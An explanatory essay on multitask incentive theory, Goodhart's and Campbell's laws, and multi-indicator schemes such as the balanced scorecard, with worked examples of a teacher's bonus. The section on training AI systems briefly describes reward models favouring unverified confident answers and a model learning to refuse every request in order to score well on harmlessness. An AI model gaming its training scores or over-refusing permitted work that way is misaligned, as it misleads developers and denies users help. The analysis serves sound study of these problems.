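# Multitask incentives and multi-indicator schemes: the theory, the institutional record, and what they predict for AI

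## What are multi-indicator incentives, and why use several measures?

A multi-indicator incentive scheme ties someone's pay, ranking or approval to several recorded measures of their work. Governments have used these schemes to manage schools and hospitals, firms have used them to set managers' bonuses, and AI developers now similarly train and select models on several scores. The schemes are mostly a response to the problems with single measures, and schoolteaching is the standard example of those problems.

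Suppose a school district pays a teacher a bonus that depends on her pupils' scores on a standardized test of spelling, arithmetic and reading. Her job also includes things the test leaves out, such as making pupils curious, or teaching them to argue a point aloud and write at length. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) took this case from a controversy in the United States at the time. Supporters of the bonus expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Opponents expected teachers to sacrifice the untested parts of the job to the tested ones, and preferred a fixed wage. Both sides could be right, because a teacher may work longer hours and still spend fewer of them on anything outside the test.

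### The terms, in one classroom

In economics, the principal is the party who wants work done and sets the rewards, and the agent is the party who does the work. Here the district is the principal and the teacher is the agent. The district wants children to be educated but cannot fully observe how educated they are, so it relies on an indicator, a recorded quantity that stands in for the goal. Incentive strength is how much the agent's reward changes when the indicator moves by one unit. If each extra point on the class average adds $100 to the teacher's pay, the incentive strength is $100 a point on test scores and zero on curiosity, however much the district values it.

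The teacher can respond to the bonus in several ways that the district did not intend. She might move two hours a week from classroom debates to spelling drills. This is effort diversion, a shift of effort from unrewarded to rewarded tasks. Nobody has lied, and the pupils do spell better, but they get less practice at debating, which none of the indicators measure.

She might instead guess which words the test will contain and have the class memorize those words alone. The scores go up and the children's general spelling does not. This is gaming: raising an indicator by actions that do not serve its purpose. (The economist Peter Smith, who drew up a longer list of harmful responses to indicators, uses the word more narrowly, for holding back performance now in order to get an easier target later.)

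Or she might change pupils' wrong answers after they have gone home, or hold back the weakest pupils' answer sheets. Both are misrepresentation, which means altering or selectively reporting the data behind an indicator.

Gaming can be dishonest without being misrepresentation. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a case, reported in newspapers in 1989, of a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes the answers to questions on the state's basic-skills tests to improve her own performance rating. This is gaming in the terms above, though most people would call it cheating, because the answer sheets truthfully recorded what the pupils wrote. An audit of the records can catch a teacher who alters answer sheets, but it would find nothing wrong in Greenville, where the remedy is tighter control of the test questions. Neither precaution prevents effort diversion,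 because a teacher who drills spelling at the expense of debate has broken no rule.

These problems also arise outside schools. A factory worker paid by the piece may make more goods of lower quality, or wear out the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom generalize from such cases in a formal model of how pay affects the way an agent divides attention among duties.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

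Two sayings about indicators recur in this literature, and people often treat them as one. Goodhart's law is that a past statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control events. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, proposed it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun to guide policy by the growth of the money supply, and each tended to choose the definition of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the definitions the banks had chosen. Goodhart recalls, in an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that he meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

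Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity can be genuine, rather than a fluke in the data, and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In the school district, pupils with high test scores may for years also have been the better writers and debaters, because good teaching improved all three. If the district notices this and starts paying teachers for scores, they have a reason to raise scores separately from the other skills. The best-known wording of the law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

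Campbell's law holds that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it exists to monitor. The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are useful. He observed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote totals, even though vote counting had far more elaborate safeguards. His explanation was that votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political purposes.

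Another of his cases, an experiment in Texarkana, closely resembles the teacher's. Private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, and that they had achieved it.

Goodhart's law concerns the measure, which stops carrying the information it once carried. Campbell's law adds that the work being measured also gets worse. If lessons shrink to fit a test, for example, the harm to pupils is a bigger problem than the test's lost value as a measure.

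### The hope behind using several measures

Replacing one indicator with another does not obviously help. Campbell summarized a large literature on Soviet industry, where planners had tried judging factories by the weight of their output, by the number of items and by monetary value. A nail factory did best on weight by making only its largest nails, and on number by making only its smallest. When judged by monetary value, factories preferred to make a single product to avoid stopping to retool. Each indicator had summarized a factory's work adequately before it became the official goal.

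A natural next step is to use the indicators together. People hope to achieve two different things by doing this, and a scheme can achieve one but not the other.

One reason to use several measures is coverage. If the test misses writing, the district can add a marked essay. If both miss curiosity, it can send an observer to lessons or ask the pupils. Each indicator covers something that another leaves out, so there is less unrewarded work for the teacher to neglect. The argument holds even if the teacher is scrupulously honest and simply spends her time on what is rewarded.

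The other hope is that using several measures makes cheating harder. Giving pupils the test answers doesn't improve their essays or what an observer sees in the classroom. A teacher who wants to fake good results must therefore fake several measures, and a class with excellent test scores and poor essays looks suspicious. This works only if no single trick raises all the indicators. If the test and the essay draw on the same short list of topics, a teacher could raise both scores by having pupils rehearse those topics.

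Like many commentators, Campbell assumed that using multiple indicators, "all recognized as imperfect", would ease the problem, but he noted that one earlier writer doubted it.

### Ridgway in 1956

That writer was V. F. Ridgway, whose short paper in the second issue of *Administrative Science Quarterly* sorted performance measurement into single, multiple and composite kinds. James Martin, an accounting professor, reports in a summary with the same title as the paper, *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, that Ridgway found undesirable consequences under all three kinds.

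The single measures went wrong in familiar ways. A public employment agency judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they held quick ones that placed very few applicants in jobs. Investigators in a law-enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of each month they picked fast, easy cases and let more urgent ones wait. Factory managers chasing monthly production records neglected repairs.

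The management writer Peter Drucker had already proposed in 1954 that firms watch eight areas, from market standing and profitability to worker attitudes and public responsibility, under the slogan of a "balanced stress on objectives". Ridgway objected that a list of measures leaves the individual to work out the trade-offs, judging whether more effort in one area will improve overall performance or do more harm elsewhere than good. If the school district gives its teacher a test score, an essay mark and an observer's rating and says only that all of them matter, she must decide for herself how much spelling practice to give up for a debate, and she may base that decision on which score is easiest to raise.

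A composite measure gives each criterion an explicit weight and adds the results into one total. Ridgway found this attractive because an agent under pressure on one criterion can no longer relieve the pressure by quietly neglecting another, since the total falls too. But he also described a composite that the Air Force used to rate its crews, which reportedly brought tension, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. This is thin evidence against composites in general, because it comes from a single organization that set crews against each other. Ridgway concluded that nobody yet understood the behavioural effects of measurement well enough, and he asked for more research.

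He was also not the first to raise the matter. A later note on the paper, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, cites related work from 1940 onwards, and Soviet investigators who, according to Ridgway, had concluded by 1940 that no single measure of a firm's success was adequate on its own. The note also highlights the paper's most quoted point, that people tend to treat a measure as defining what is important in their job, even when it was introduced purely for information.

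InformIT's *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations* separates motivational measurement, which aims to change what people do, from informational measurement, which should leave behaviour unchanged so that the figures show what would have happened without the measurement. A held-out measure, one that the principal records but never rewards, is informational. The district might give a sample of pupils a different test every few years, without rewarding the results, to check whether the gains on the rewarded test are real. Keeping such a measure unrewarded takes some discipline because, as Behn (2003) warns in *Why Measure Performance?*, somebody can and will use almost any measure to evaluate the agency, whatever the reason for collecting it. Behn lists eight purposes for which public managers use measures, including budgeting, motivating and learning, and argues that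 no one measure suits them all.

### The balanced scorecard

The best-known multi-indicator design in business came from Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who proposed the balanced scorecard in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992. It is a management report that sets a firm's financial results beside measures of three other kinds, with each group answering a question:

- Financial: how does the firm look to its shareholders?
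- Customer: how do customers see it?
- Internal processes: what must it excel at?
- Learning and growth (the 1992 article called this "innovation and learning"): can it go on improving and creating value?

Managers choose a handful of measures under each heading to suit the firm's strategy. Kaplan and Norton complained, in a passage that Behn quotes, that traditional measurement had a "control bias", meaning that companies used it to specify the actions employees should take and then check whether they had taken them. They wanted senior managers to look at all the headings together, so that they could see when an improvement in one area had made another worse. For instance, a firm can raise this year's profit by cancelling staff training. That looks like success on a purely financial report, but a scorecard that includes training shows the cut alongside the profit.

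The scorecard, when used as a report, is a set of what Ridgway called multiple measures, and it leaves managers with the problem of judgement he described. A firm that pays bonuses on a weighted sum of the scorecard's entries has turned it into a composite.

### Training an AI system on a score

AI developers face a version of the district's problem. A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces. Developers first adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of writing. The model can then produce fluent text, but not necessarily text that anyone would want from an assistant, so developers train it further using scores. The model produces several answers to a request, some procedure scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring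 answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

For some tasks a simple program can do the scoring, by checking a sum or running code. But no simple program can tell whether an answer was honest or considerate, and people cannot rate answers as fast as training requires. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human judgements, often by asking raters which of two answers is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. Its predictions serve as the score. They are estimates of what raters would say, which is itself only a proxy for what the developers want. If raters tend to prefer confident answers because they have no time to check them, the reward model will give confident answers high scores, and training on those scores will make answers more confident.

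An alignment metric is a score meant to show whether a system behaves as its developers intend, and the reasons for having several are the same as in the classroom. A system trained only to avoid harmful answers could score very well by refusing every request, and one trained only to be helpful could score well by explaining to anyone who asks how to make a poison. So developers score helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and other qualities separately. They may add the scores with weights, as in Ridgway's composites, or require a minimum on one while trying to raise another. They may also keep some metrics out of training and use them to decide which version of a model to release. Selecting a version this way still exerts optimization pressure, which is how hard a training or selection process pushes a system towards higher scores. If a developer builds twenty versions and releases the one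 that looks most honest on a test, the test has affected the outcome even though no version was trained on it.

The developers are much like the school district, because they want something they cannot fully observe and reward several recorded quantities in its place. It is far less clear whether the model is like the teacher. She has limited hours, finds some tasks more tiring than others, knows what the district wants from her, and can decide to teach debate anyway. Training adjusts a model's parameters whether or not anything in the model cares about reward. Public services, medical practices, firms and universities have decades of experience with using several indicators at once to manage people like her. The question is how much of that experience helps predict the effects of training on several alignment metrics.

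## Why does rewarding one task draw effort from another?

A bonus for test scores doesn't necessarily reduce the time a teacher spends on classroom debates, because she could work longer hours. Whether it does depends on how much harder one kind of work becomes when she does more of the other, and on how much of each she would do without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom included both factors in a model of pay, which also shows how strong the bonus should be.

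### The parts of the model

The agent has several tasks and chooses an amount of effort for each, where effort can mean hours or attention. The letter t stands for the whole list of efforts, t₁, t₂ and so on. The other symbols are:

- C(t), the agent's private cost: the money value of the tiredness, boredom and lost free time that these efforts bring. Any enjoyment of the work counts as a negative cost.
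- B(t), the benefit to the principal, also in money. The principal need not be able to observe it.
- x, the list of indicators. Each one equals the effort on its task plus a random error, so x₁ = t₁ + ε₁. The errors average zero and follow the normal bell curve. The variance σ² describes how widely an error is spread, and Σ is a table holding the variances of all the errors and the extent to which they move together.
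- α, the list of reward rates (the incentive strengths), and β, a fixed salary. The wage is linear: w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + β.
- r, the agent's risk aversion, or how strongly she dislikes uncertain pay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that each extra hour of work costs the agent more than the last, and brings the principal less.

Because the indicators contain errors, a wage that depends on them is partly a lottery. The agent values it at its average minus a deduction for risk, which in this model is half of r times the variance of her pay. With one rewarded task the deduction is ½rα²σ², so doubling the rate quadruples the cost of risk. With several tasks, the whole arrangement is worth this much to her:

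αᵀt + β − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

Here αᵀt is shorthand for each rate times its effort, added up, and αᵀΣα is the variance of her pay. The principal keeps B(t) − αᵀt − β. When the two amounts are added together the wage cancels, since it only moves money from one party to the other, and what remains is their joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

The salary β does not appear in the joint surplus, so the principal can choose the rates that maximize the surplus and use the salary to divide it. Below, the "best" rates are the ones that maximize this surplus, which are often not the ones that produce the most work.

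### How the agent divides her effort

The agent takes the rates as given and adds effort to each task for as long as the extra pay exceeds the extra cost. She stops where the two are equal:

αᵢ = Cᵢ(t) for every task i

Cᵢ is the marginal cost of task i, the increase in her private cost from a little more effort on that task. An unmeasured task has a reward rate of zero, so she works at it until its marginal cost reaches zero. Up to that point she is glad to do the work for its own sake.

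Suppose that spelling drills are task 1, debate is task 2, and the test measures only the drills. The effect of a higher bonus on debate depends on C₁₂, the change in the marginal cost of debate when the teacher does a little more drilling. If the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive, because an extra hour of drills leaves her with less energy for debate. A higher bonus makes her drill more, which raises the marginal cost of debate above zero, and she cuts back on debate until it returns to zero. Each unit of debate she cuts lowers that marginal cost by C₂₂, the rate at which it rises as she does more debate. Each extra unit of drilling therefore reduces debate by C₁₂/C₂₂ units.

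This is effort diversion. The teacher may value debate exactly as much as before, but an hour of it now costs her more.

### The best reward rates

A principal who understands this response can allow for it when setting the rates. A small increase in effort changes the joint surplus in three ways. It brings the principal the marginal benefits, written B′. It costs the agent her marginal costs, which equal α because she has already matched them to the rates. And it requires different rates, which change the cost of risk. To move the efforts a little, the principal must move the rates by the amounts in [Cᵢⱼ], the table of all the second derivatives of cost (C₁₁, C₁₂ and so on), and this adds r[Cᵢⱼ]Σα to the cost of risk. At the best rates the gains and costs balance:

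B′ = α + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σα

Solving for the rates gives

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

I is the identity matrix, which acts like the number 1 in matrix multiplication, and the exponent −1 means taking the inverse, the matrix version of dividing.

The formula is easiest to read when the tasks don't affect each other's costs and their measurement errors are unrelated. The rate for each task is then αᵢ = Bᵢ/(1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²), which doesn't depend on the other tasks. The principal sets the rate below the task's marginal value, Bᵢ, by more when the agent is more averse to risk (a larger r), the indicator is noisier (a larger σᵢ²), or effort responds less to pay (a larger Cᵢᵢ).

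In the general formula, interactions between tasks enter through the agent's costs, with no separate term for interactions in the principal's benefit. For example, rewarding spelling can draw a teacher's effort away from debate because the two compete for the same time and energy, even if each makes the other more valuable to a child's education.

### When only one task has an indicator

For the teacher, Holmstrom and Milgrom treat debate as a task whose indicator has infinite variance, which is the same as having no indicator. The general formula then reduces to one for the bonus on drills, and a short argument gives the same result. One more unit of drilling brings the district B₁ but removes C₁₂/C₂₂ units of debate, each worth B₂. The marginal cost to the teacher is α₁ for drilling and zero for debate. To get the extra unit, the district must raise the bonus by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which adds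 rσ²α₁ times that amount to the cost of risk. Setting benefits equal to costs gives

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of the drilling minus the value of the debate it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus to allow for risk, as it would in a job with only one task.

If the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative, so the second term on the top line becomes an addition. For example, a teacher who prepares a careful spelling lesson may have done half the preparation for a debate on the same text. Rewarding the test then also encourages debate, so the district should pay a higher bonus than if the tasks were unrelated.

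Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains why the bonus should fall when tasks are substitutes. Its example is a firm that can count its sales exactly but has only patchy information about its reputation. Suppose the firm pays its salesperson the full value of each sale. She then keeps selling until the extra sales from a little more effort would only just make up for that effort. If the firm lowers the rate slightly, the sales it loses are worth little more than the effort she saves. But the lower rate also frees some of her time for customer care, which the firm has been getting too little of. The full rate is therefore too high, even though the sales figures contain no error. Holmström concludes that a firm can encourage work that is hard to measure either by paying for it on whatever poor indicator exists or by paying less for the work that competes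 with it.

### A worked example

Let drills and debate be equally valuable to the district, so that B = t₁ + t₂, and let the teacher's cost be

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + ½t₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂)

The squared terms make each task harder the more she does of it. The middle term makes the tasks substitutes, with C₁₂ = ½ and C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1. The last term represents her own willingness to work. The first units of effort on either task give her more satisfaction than trouble, so she does some of both without any reward. The example assumes rσ² = 1.

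Her two conditions are t₁ + ½t₂ − 1 = α₁ for drills and t₂ + ½t₁ − 1 = 0 for debate. Solving them gives t₁ = ⅔ + (4/3)α₁ and t₂ = ⅔ − ⅔α₁. The formula for the best bonus gives (1 − ½)/(1 + ¾) = 2/7, or about 29 cents for each dollar's worth of drilling.

| Bonus rate | Drills (t₁) | Debate (t₂) | Benefit to district | Teacher's private cost | Cost of risk | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
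| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2/7 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 1.52 | −0.61 | 0.04 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A bonus of 1 pays the teacher the full value of her drilling, and she gives up debate. The district still benefits more than it would with no bonus, because in this example the tasks are only partial substitutes and her total effort rises. But she loses 0.67 of satisfaction in her work and bears 0.50 of risk, so the district must pay her 1.17 more to keep her as well off as before, which exceeds the 0.67 of extra benefit. Any bonus above 4/7 leaves the teacher and the district worse off together than a plain salary would.

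Even the best bonus on drills alone adds little to the surplus, which is 2.00 under a plain salary. If the district could observe both tasks perfectly, it would pay the full rate on each, the teacher would put 1.33 into each, and the surplus would be 2.67. The best bonus on drills closes a seventh of that gap.

With the other numbers unchanged, the best bonus would be ½ if the tasks had no effect on each other's cost (C₁₂ = 0). If they were complements to the same degree that they are now substitutes (C₁₂ = −½), the best bonus would be 6/7, which would raise drills from 2 to 3.14 and debate from 2 to 2.57.

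The best bonus also depends on the value of the unmeasured task. If a unit of debate is worth twice as much as a unit of drilling, the best bonus is zero, however accurate the test. If it is worth three times as much, the formula gives −2/7, so the district would do best to fine the teacher for good scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this, but point out that an agent can often lower measured performance without effort. A teacher facing a fine could tell her class to leave half the paper blank. The district would then do best to pay nothing for test scores, even if the test were perfectly reliable and the district valued spelling.

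### Why unpaid effort matters

Without the last term in the cost function, the teacher would do nothing unless paid, and she would never hold a debate, whatever the bonus on drills. Rewarding drills could then take no effort away from debate, and the best bonus would rise from 2/7 to 1/2. So the case against strong incentives depends on the agent already doing something valuable without being paid for it.

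Earlier models usually assumed that agents don't work without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this assumption is harmless in a model with a single task, because the work an agent would do without incentives doesn't affect the best contract. When there are several tasks, that work can matter a great deal. They assume instead that people enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only to go beyond it.

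Some tasks are unpleasant from the first minute. To get any effort on one of these, the principal must set a rate high enough to compensate the agent for that first minute, and the agent must bear the risk that comes with such a rate. Incentives for a disliked task therefore have a fixed cost, and the principal may do best not to ask for the task at all.

### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 gives conditions under which the principal should pay no bonus. Their example is home remodelling, where delays are common and can be very disruptive. Contracts with homeowners still seldom reward finishing on time, though commercial building contracts often do.

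Suppose a builder can spend his time on speed, which the homeowner can measure, or on care, which she cannot. Care here means courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. The proposition needs two main assumptions. The first is that care is essential, so a job done with none is worth nothing to the homeowner, however fast it goes. The second is that the two uses of time are perfect substitutes for the builder. An hour of one is exactly as tiring as an hour of the other, so how tiring he finds the work depends only on his total hours. He is also willing to work a certain number of hours, say forty a week, for a fixed wage.

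Under a fixed wage, the worker works his forty hours and doesn't mind how he divides them among tasks, so the homeowner can ask for the mix she likes best. The job has some value to her, and his pay carries no risk.

Suppose she adds a reward for speed, however small. An hour of care earns him nothing, while an hour of speed takes the same effort and earns something. He puts all his time into speed, and the job becomes worthless. He may also work more than forty hours, a burden he wouldn't take on without extra pay, and his wage may now be uncertain. Their joint surplus is lower than under the fixed wage.

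The homeowner's only other option is to penalize speed. The builder then spends no time on it and works at most his forty hours, all on care. But she could have asked him to spend all forty hours on care under the fixed wage, without exposing him to any risk, and she would usually have preferred a mix of speed and care. A penalty is therefore no better than the fixed wage, and since a reward for speed is worse, the best rate is zero.

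This proof holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk, because the risk deductions are then zero and the ranking stays the same.

The proposition is strict because it rests on strict assumptions. With perfect substitutes, a reward of one cent an hour moves all of the builder's time to the rewarded task, whereas in the teacher's example a bonus of 2/7 reduced debate only from 0.67 to 0.48. Most people probably tire of doing one thing all day, so the gradual response seems more realistic, and it points to a weak bonus rather than none. If care were valuable but not essential, the homeowner might reasonably prefer a fast and careless job to a balanced one at a normal pace, and would then reward speed. And if the builder made no effort without a reward for it, a fixed wage would get the homeowner no work.

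The proposition also assumes that the homeowner has no measure of care. If she had even a rough one, she could reward both speed and care. A builder who finds the two equally tiring will work on both only if they pay the same rate, so the rate for speed would have to match what she could sensibly pay for care based on that rough measure.

### Risk aversion and the linear wage

Economists had long explained weak incentives as a way for employers to insure workers against bad luck by paying them steadily. On that account, a worker who doesn't mind risk should pay the employer a fee and keep everything she produces. A market trader who rents a stall has this arrangement, and nobody needs to supervise him.

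Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "risk aversion is not essential" to their analysis, because the arrangement fails whenever nobody can observe the benefit well enough to transfer it. A district cannot sell a teacher the value of her pupils' education. In the worked example, removing the cost of risk (rσ² = 0) raises the best bonus from 2/7 to ½, which is still only half the value of the drilling. The remaining reduction is entirely an allowance for the lost debate.

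They also show that the cost can arise without measurement error. If the agent can spend resources manipulating the indicator, the principal must balance that waste against the extra work, and the best rates can be exactly the same as in the version with noise.

The assumption that pay rises in a straight line with the indicators needs more defence, because real schemes often have targets and caps. Holmstrom and Milgrom first justified it in a 1987 paper. In their model, the agent can adjust her effort continuously as she watches her results accumulate. They found that the best wage was linear in the final total and that she worked at a steady pace throughout. Holmström's lecture gives the intuition with a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far short near the end of the month, or has already passed the target, she may hold sales over to get a head start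 on the next month's target. Under a linear wage every sale earns the same, so she has no reason to wait. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, as with piece rates and commissions.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives linear pay partial support. It considers a principal who has several tasks to reward and wants the contract with the best worst case. The principal knows the average signal that each level of effort produces, but nothing else about how the signals vary. Zuo proves that for any contract, there is a linear one that does at least as well by this standard, partly because the average payment under a linear contract depends only on the average signals. However, the agent in Zuo's model is indifferent to risk and finds all work costly from the start. The proof therefore does not directly cover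 a teacher who would hold some debates unpaid, and that unpaid effort produces the diversion.

Other results also count against linear contracts. *Gaussian Agency problems with memory and Linear Contracts* (2022) finds that, in a broader class of multitask models with normally distributed shocks, the best contract is linear only in special cases. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) drops the linear wage and also objects that the 1991 analysis takes the indicators as given and ignores the cost of collecting them. It argues that a principal with a limited assessment budget should consider how inclined the agent is to shirk each task when deciding which to assess more closely.

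These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 2/7, but the diversion of effort requires much weaker assumptions. A teacher whose bonus depends on reaching a target also drills more when an extra point would earn her money, and if drilling makes debate more tiring, she holds fewer debates.

### The contracts that the model was meant to explain

Holmström and Milgrom wanted to know why employers use so little incentive pay even when they have good measures of output. They drew partly on studies of the American electronics industry by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein. Some firms sold through their own employees, others through independent representatives, and many used both in different districts. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. Holmström adds that the employees were on fixed wages, while the representatives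 earned only commission.

The model can produce this pattern if good selling also builds customer goodwill that nobody can measure. An independent representative owns the customer relationship, so he has his own reason to look after it and needs a strong commission to keep him making sales today. An employee doesn't own the relationship, so a strong commission would lead her to neglect it, while a fixed wage leaves her willing to divide her time as the firm asks.

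Incentives differed in a similar way in fast food. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees and the managers of company-owned restaurants ran almost identical businesses, but franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, while the managers typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain how firms divide tasks between jobs and why they restrict personal business at work.

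All this evidence is indirect, because it concerns which contracts firms choose, and firms may have other reasons for choosing them. In home remodelling, for example, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that owners often change the design partway through, which would cancel any clause about finishing on time. None of these comparisons tests the model's central prediction about behaviour, which is that workers given a new bonus for one task will neglect others.

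## When does adding a measure help, and when does it harm?

A district that pays teachers for spelling scores might add a second indicator, such as an essay mark. Economists usually start from the informativeness principle, which says that a new signal has value whenever it reveals something about the agent's effort that the existing signals don't. Holmstrom (1979) proved this in *Moral hazard and observability* for a principal who can see the agent's output but not the agent's effort. He counts a signal as valuable if some contract that uses it makes both parties strictly better off than the best contract that ignores it.

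According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists consider the informativeness principle the most robust result in the study of hidden effort, and several have judged chief executives' pay by looking for informative signals that the contracts leave out. The proof has conditions that a school district doesn't meet, so it doesn't show that a district should add indicators freely.

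### What the informativeness principle promises

Let x be the output, a the agent's effort and y the new signal. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of x and y has the form

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the second factor, alongside x, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Rewarding y would then only add randomness to the agent's pay. In every other case, y is informative.

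A signal can be informative even if effort does not affect it. Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. One component of the machine is outside his control. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays him more for the same running time when that component caused the breakdown.

Very noisy signals have value too, because the principal can give them very small weights. As the weight shrinks, the loss from added risk falls faster than the gain from extra effort, so at a small enough weight the gain is larger.

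The principle doesn't establish how large the gain is, and it assumes that collecting the signal and writing it into the contract are free. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb show that the gain from a more precise signal can fall towards zero. When a signal is expensive, Holmstrom suggests collecting it only after bad results, or at random. He also warns that an informative signal may not help a principal who has limited herself to simple contracts, such as linear ones.

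For schools, the most important assumption is that the agent has only one kind of effort and the principal can observe what it produces. Under that assumption, extra signals help only by reducing the agent's risk, so Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent. A school district cannot observe the full value of its pupils' education, and its teachers divide their effort among several tasks. The district wants a second indicator mainly to change that division, so a signal that is informative about effort could still encourage the wrong kind of effort.

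### The geometry of distortion

Distortion is the mismatch between what raises an indicator and what raises the principal's true benefit. In Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), a measure's usefulness depends on two properties, distortion and risk. In his 1992 model, the agent meets different circumstances that the principal can't tell apart, and the measure gives too much credit in some and too little in others. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this model is mathematically the same as one with several tasks.

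Let the vector b list the value to the principal of one unit of effort on each task. Let the vector m list a measure's sensitivities, meaning how many points it rises for one unit of effort on each task. We can draw both vectors as arrows in a space with one dimension per task.

Suppose that the agent's cost is half the sum of her squared efforts, ½(t₁² + t₂² + …). The tasks then have no effect on each other's cost, and she does nothing without pay. If the measure pays α a point, a little more effort on task i earns her αmᵢ per unit and costs her tᵢ per unit, so she chooses tᵢ = αmᵢ. Her effort vector therefore points in the same direction as m, and a higher rate increases her effort on the measured tasks without changing the balance between them. Corts (2007) makes the same point about salespeople, arguing that a firm that measures only sales cannot change the balance between selling and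 customer care.

With several measures, her efforts are

t = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + …

The principal can induce any combination of efforts that she can build by scaling, reversing and adding these arrows. This set of combinations is the span of the measures. The agent never chooses a combination outside it, however high the rates.

If there is no noise, the joint surplus is b·t − ½t·t, where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The surplus is largest when t = b, and for any other efforts it falls short by half the squared distance between b and t. The principal should therefore choose the point in the span that is closest to b. With one measure, that means a rate of

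α = (b·m)/(m·m) = (|b|/|m|) cos θ

where |b| and |m| are the lengths of the arrows and θ is the angle between them. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, calls the two parts of this formula scaling and alignment. If a little effort produces a great many points, the rate per point should be low. The rate should also be low if the arrows point in very different directions, because most of the work it encourages is then the wrong work. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that a noiseless measure used alone achieves a share cos²θ of the largest possible surplus.

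None of this depends on how closely the measure and the benefit have moved together in the past. Gibbons explains, following Baker, that a division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price may be highly correlated simply because the business cycle moves both. A manager whose pay depends on earnings can still raise them by neglecting the long-term work that supports the share price.

### An example with three tasks and a trick

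Suppose the teacher's tasks are spelling drills, writing and debate, and a unit of effort on any of them is worth 1 to the district, so b = (1, 1, 1). If the district could reward all three accurately, the teacher would put one unit of effort into each. The benefit would be 3 and her cost of effort 1.5, leaving a surplus of 1.5.

A spelling test responds only to drills, so m₁ = (1, 0, 0). The best rate is 1, the teacher puts one unit into drills, and the surplus is 0.5. The district and the teacher together lose 1 because she does no writing or debate. Adding an essay mark that responds only to writing, m₂ = (0, 1, 0), halves this loss, because she now puts one unit into writing too and leaves out only debate.

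Now suppose that the teacher can also raise essay marks by coaching pupils to memorize model essays, and that this coaching is worth nothing to the district. With coaching as a fourth activity, b = (1, 1, 1, 0). One unit of writing lessons raises the essay mark by 1 and one unit of coaching raises it by 2, so m₂ = (0, 1, 0, 2).

| Rewarded indicators | Drills | Writing | Debate | Coaching | Surplus | Loss |
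|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Test and clean essay mark, weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Test and coachable essay mark, weight 1/5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Test and coachable essay mark, weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1.0 | 2.5 |

The formula gives a best weight of 1/5 for the coachable essay mark, and the gain is only 0.1. The essay mark still helps, as the informativeness principle predicts.

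A district that didn't know about the coaching would probably give the essay mark the same weight as the test. It would get its full unit of writing, but the teacher would also put two units into coaching, which would cost her 2 and benefit nobody. The surplus would be 1.5 lower than with the test alone. The district would bear that loss if it had to raise her salary to keep her.

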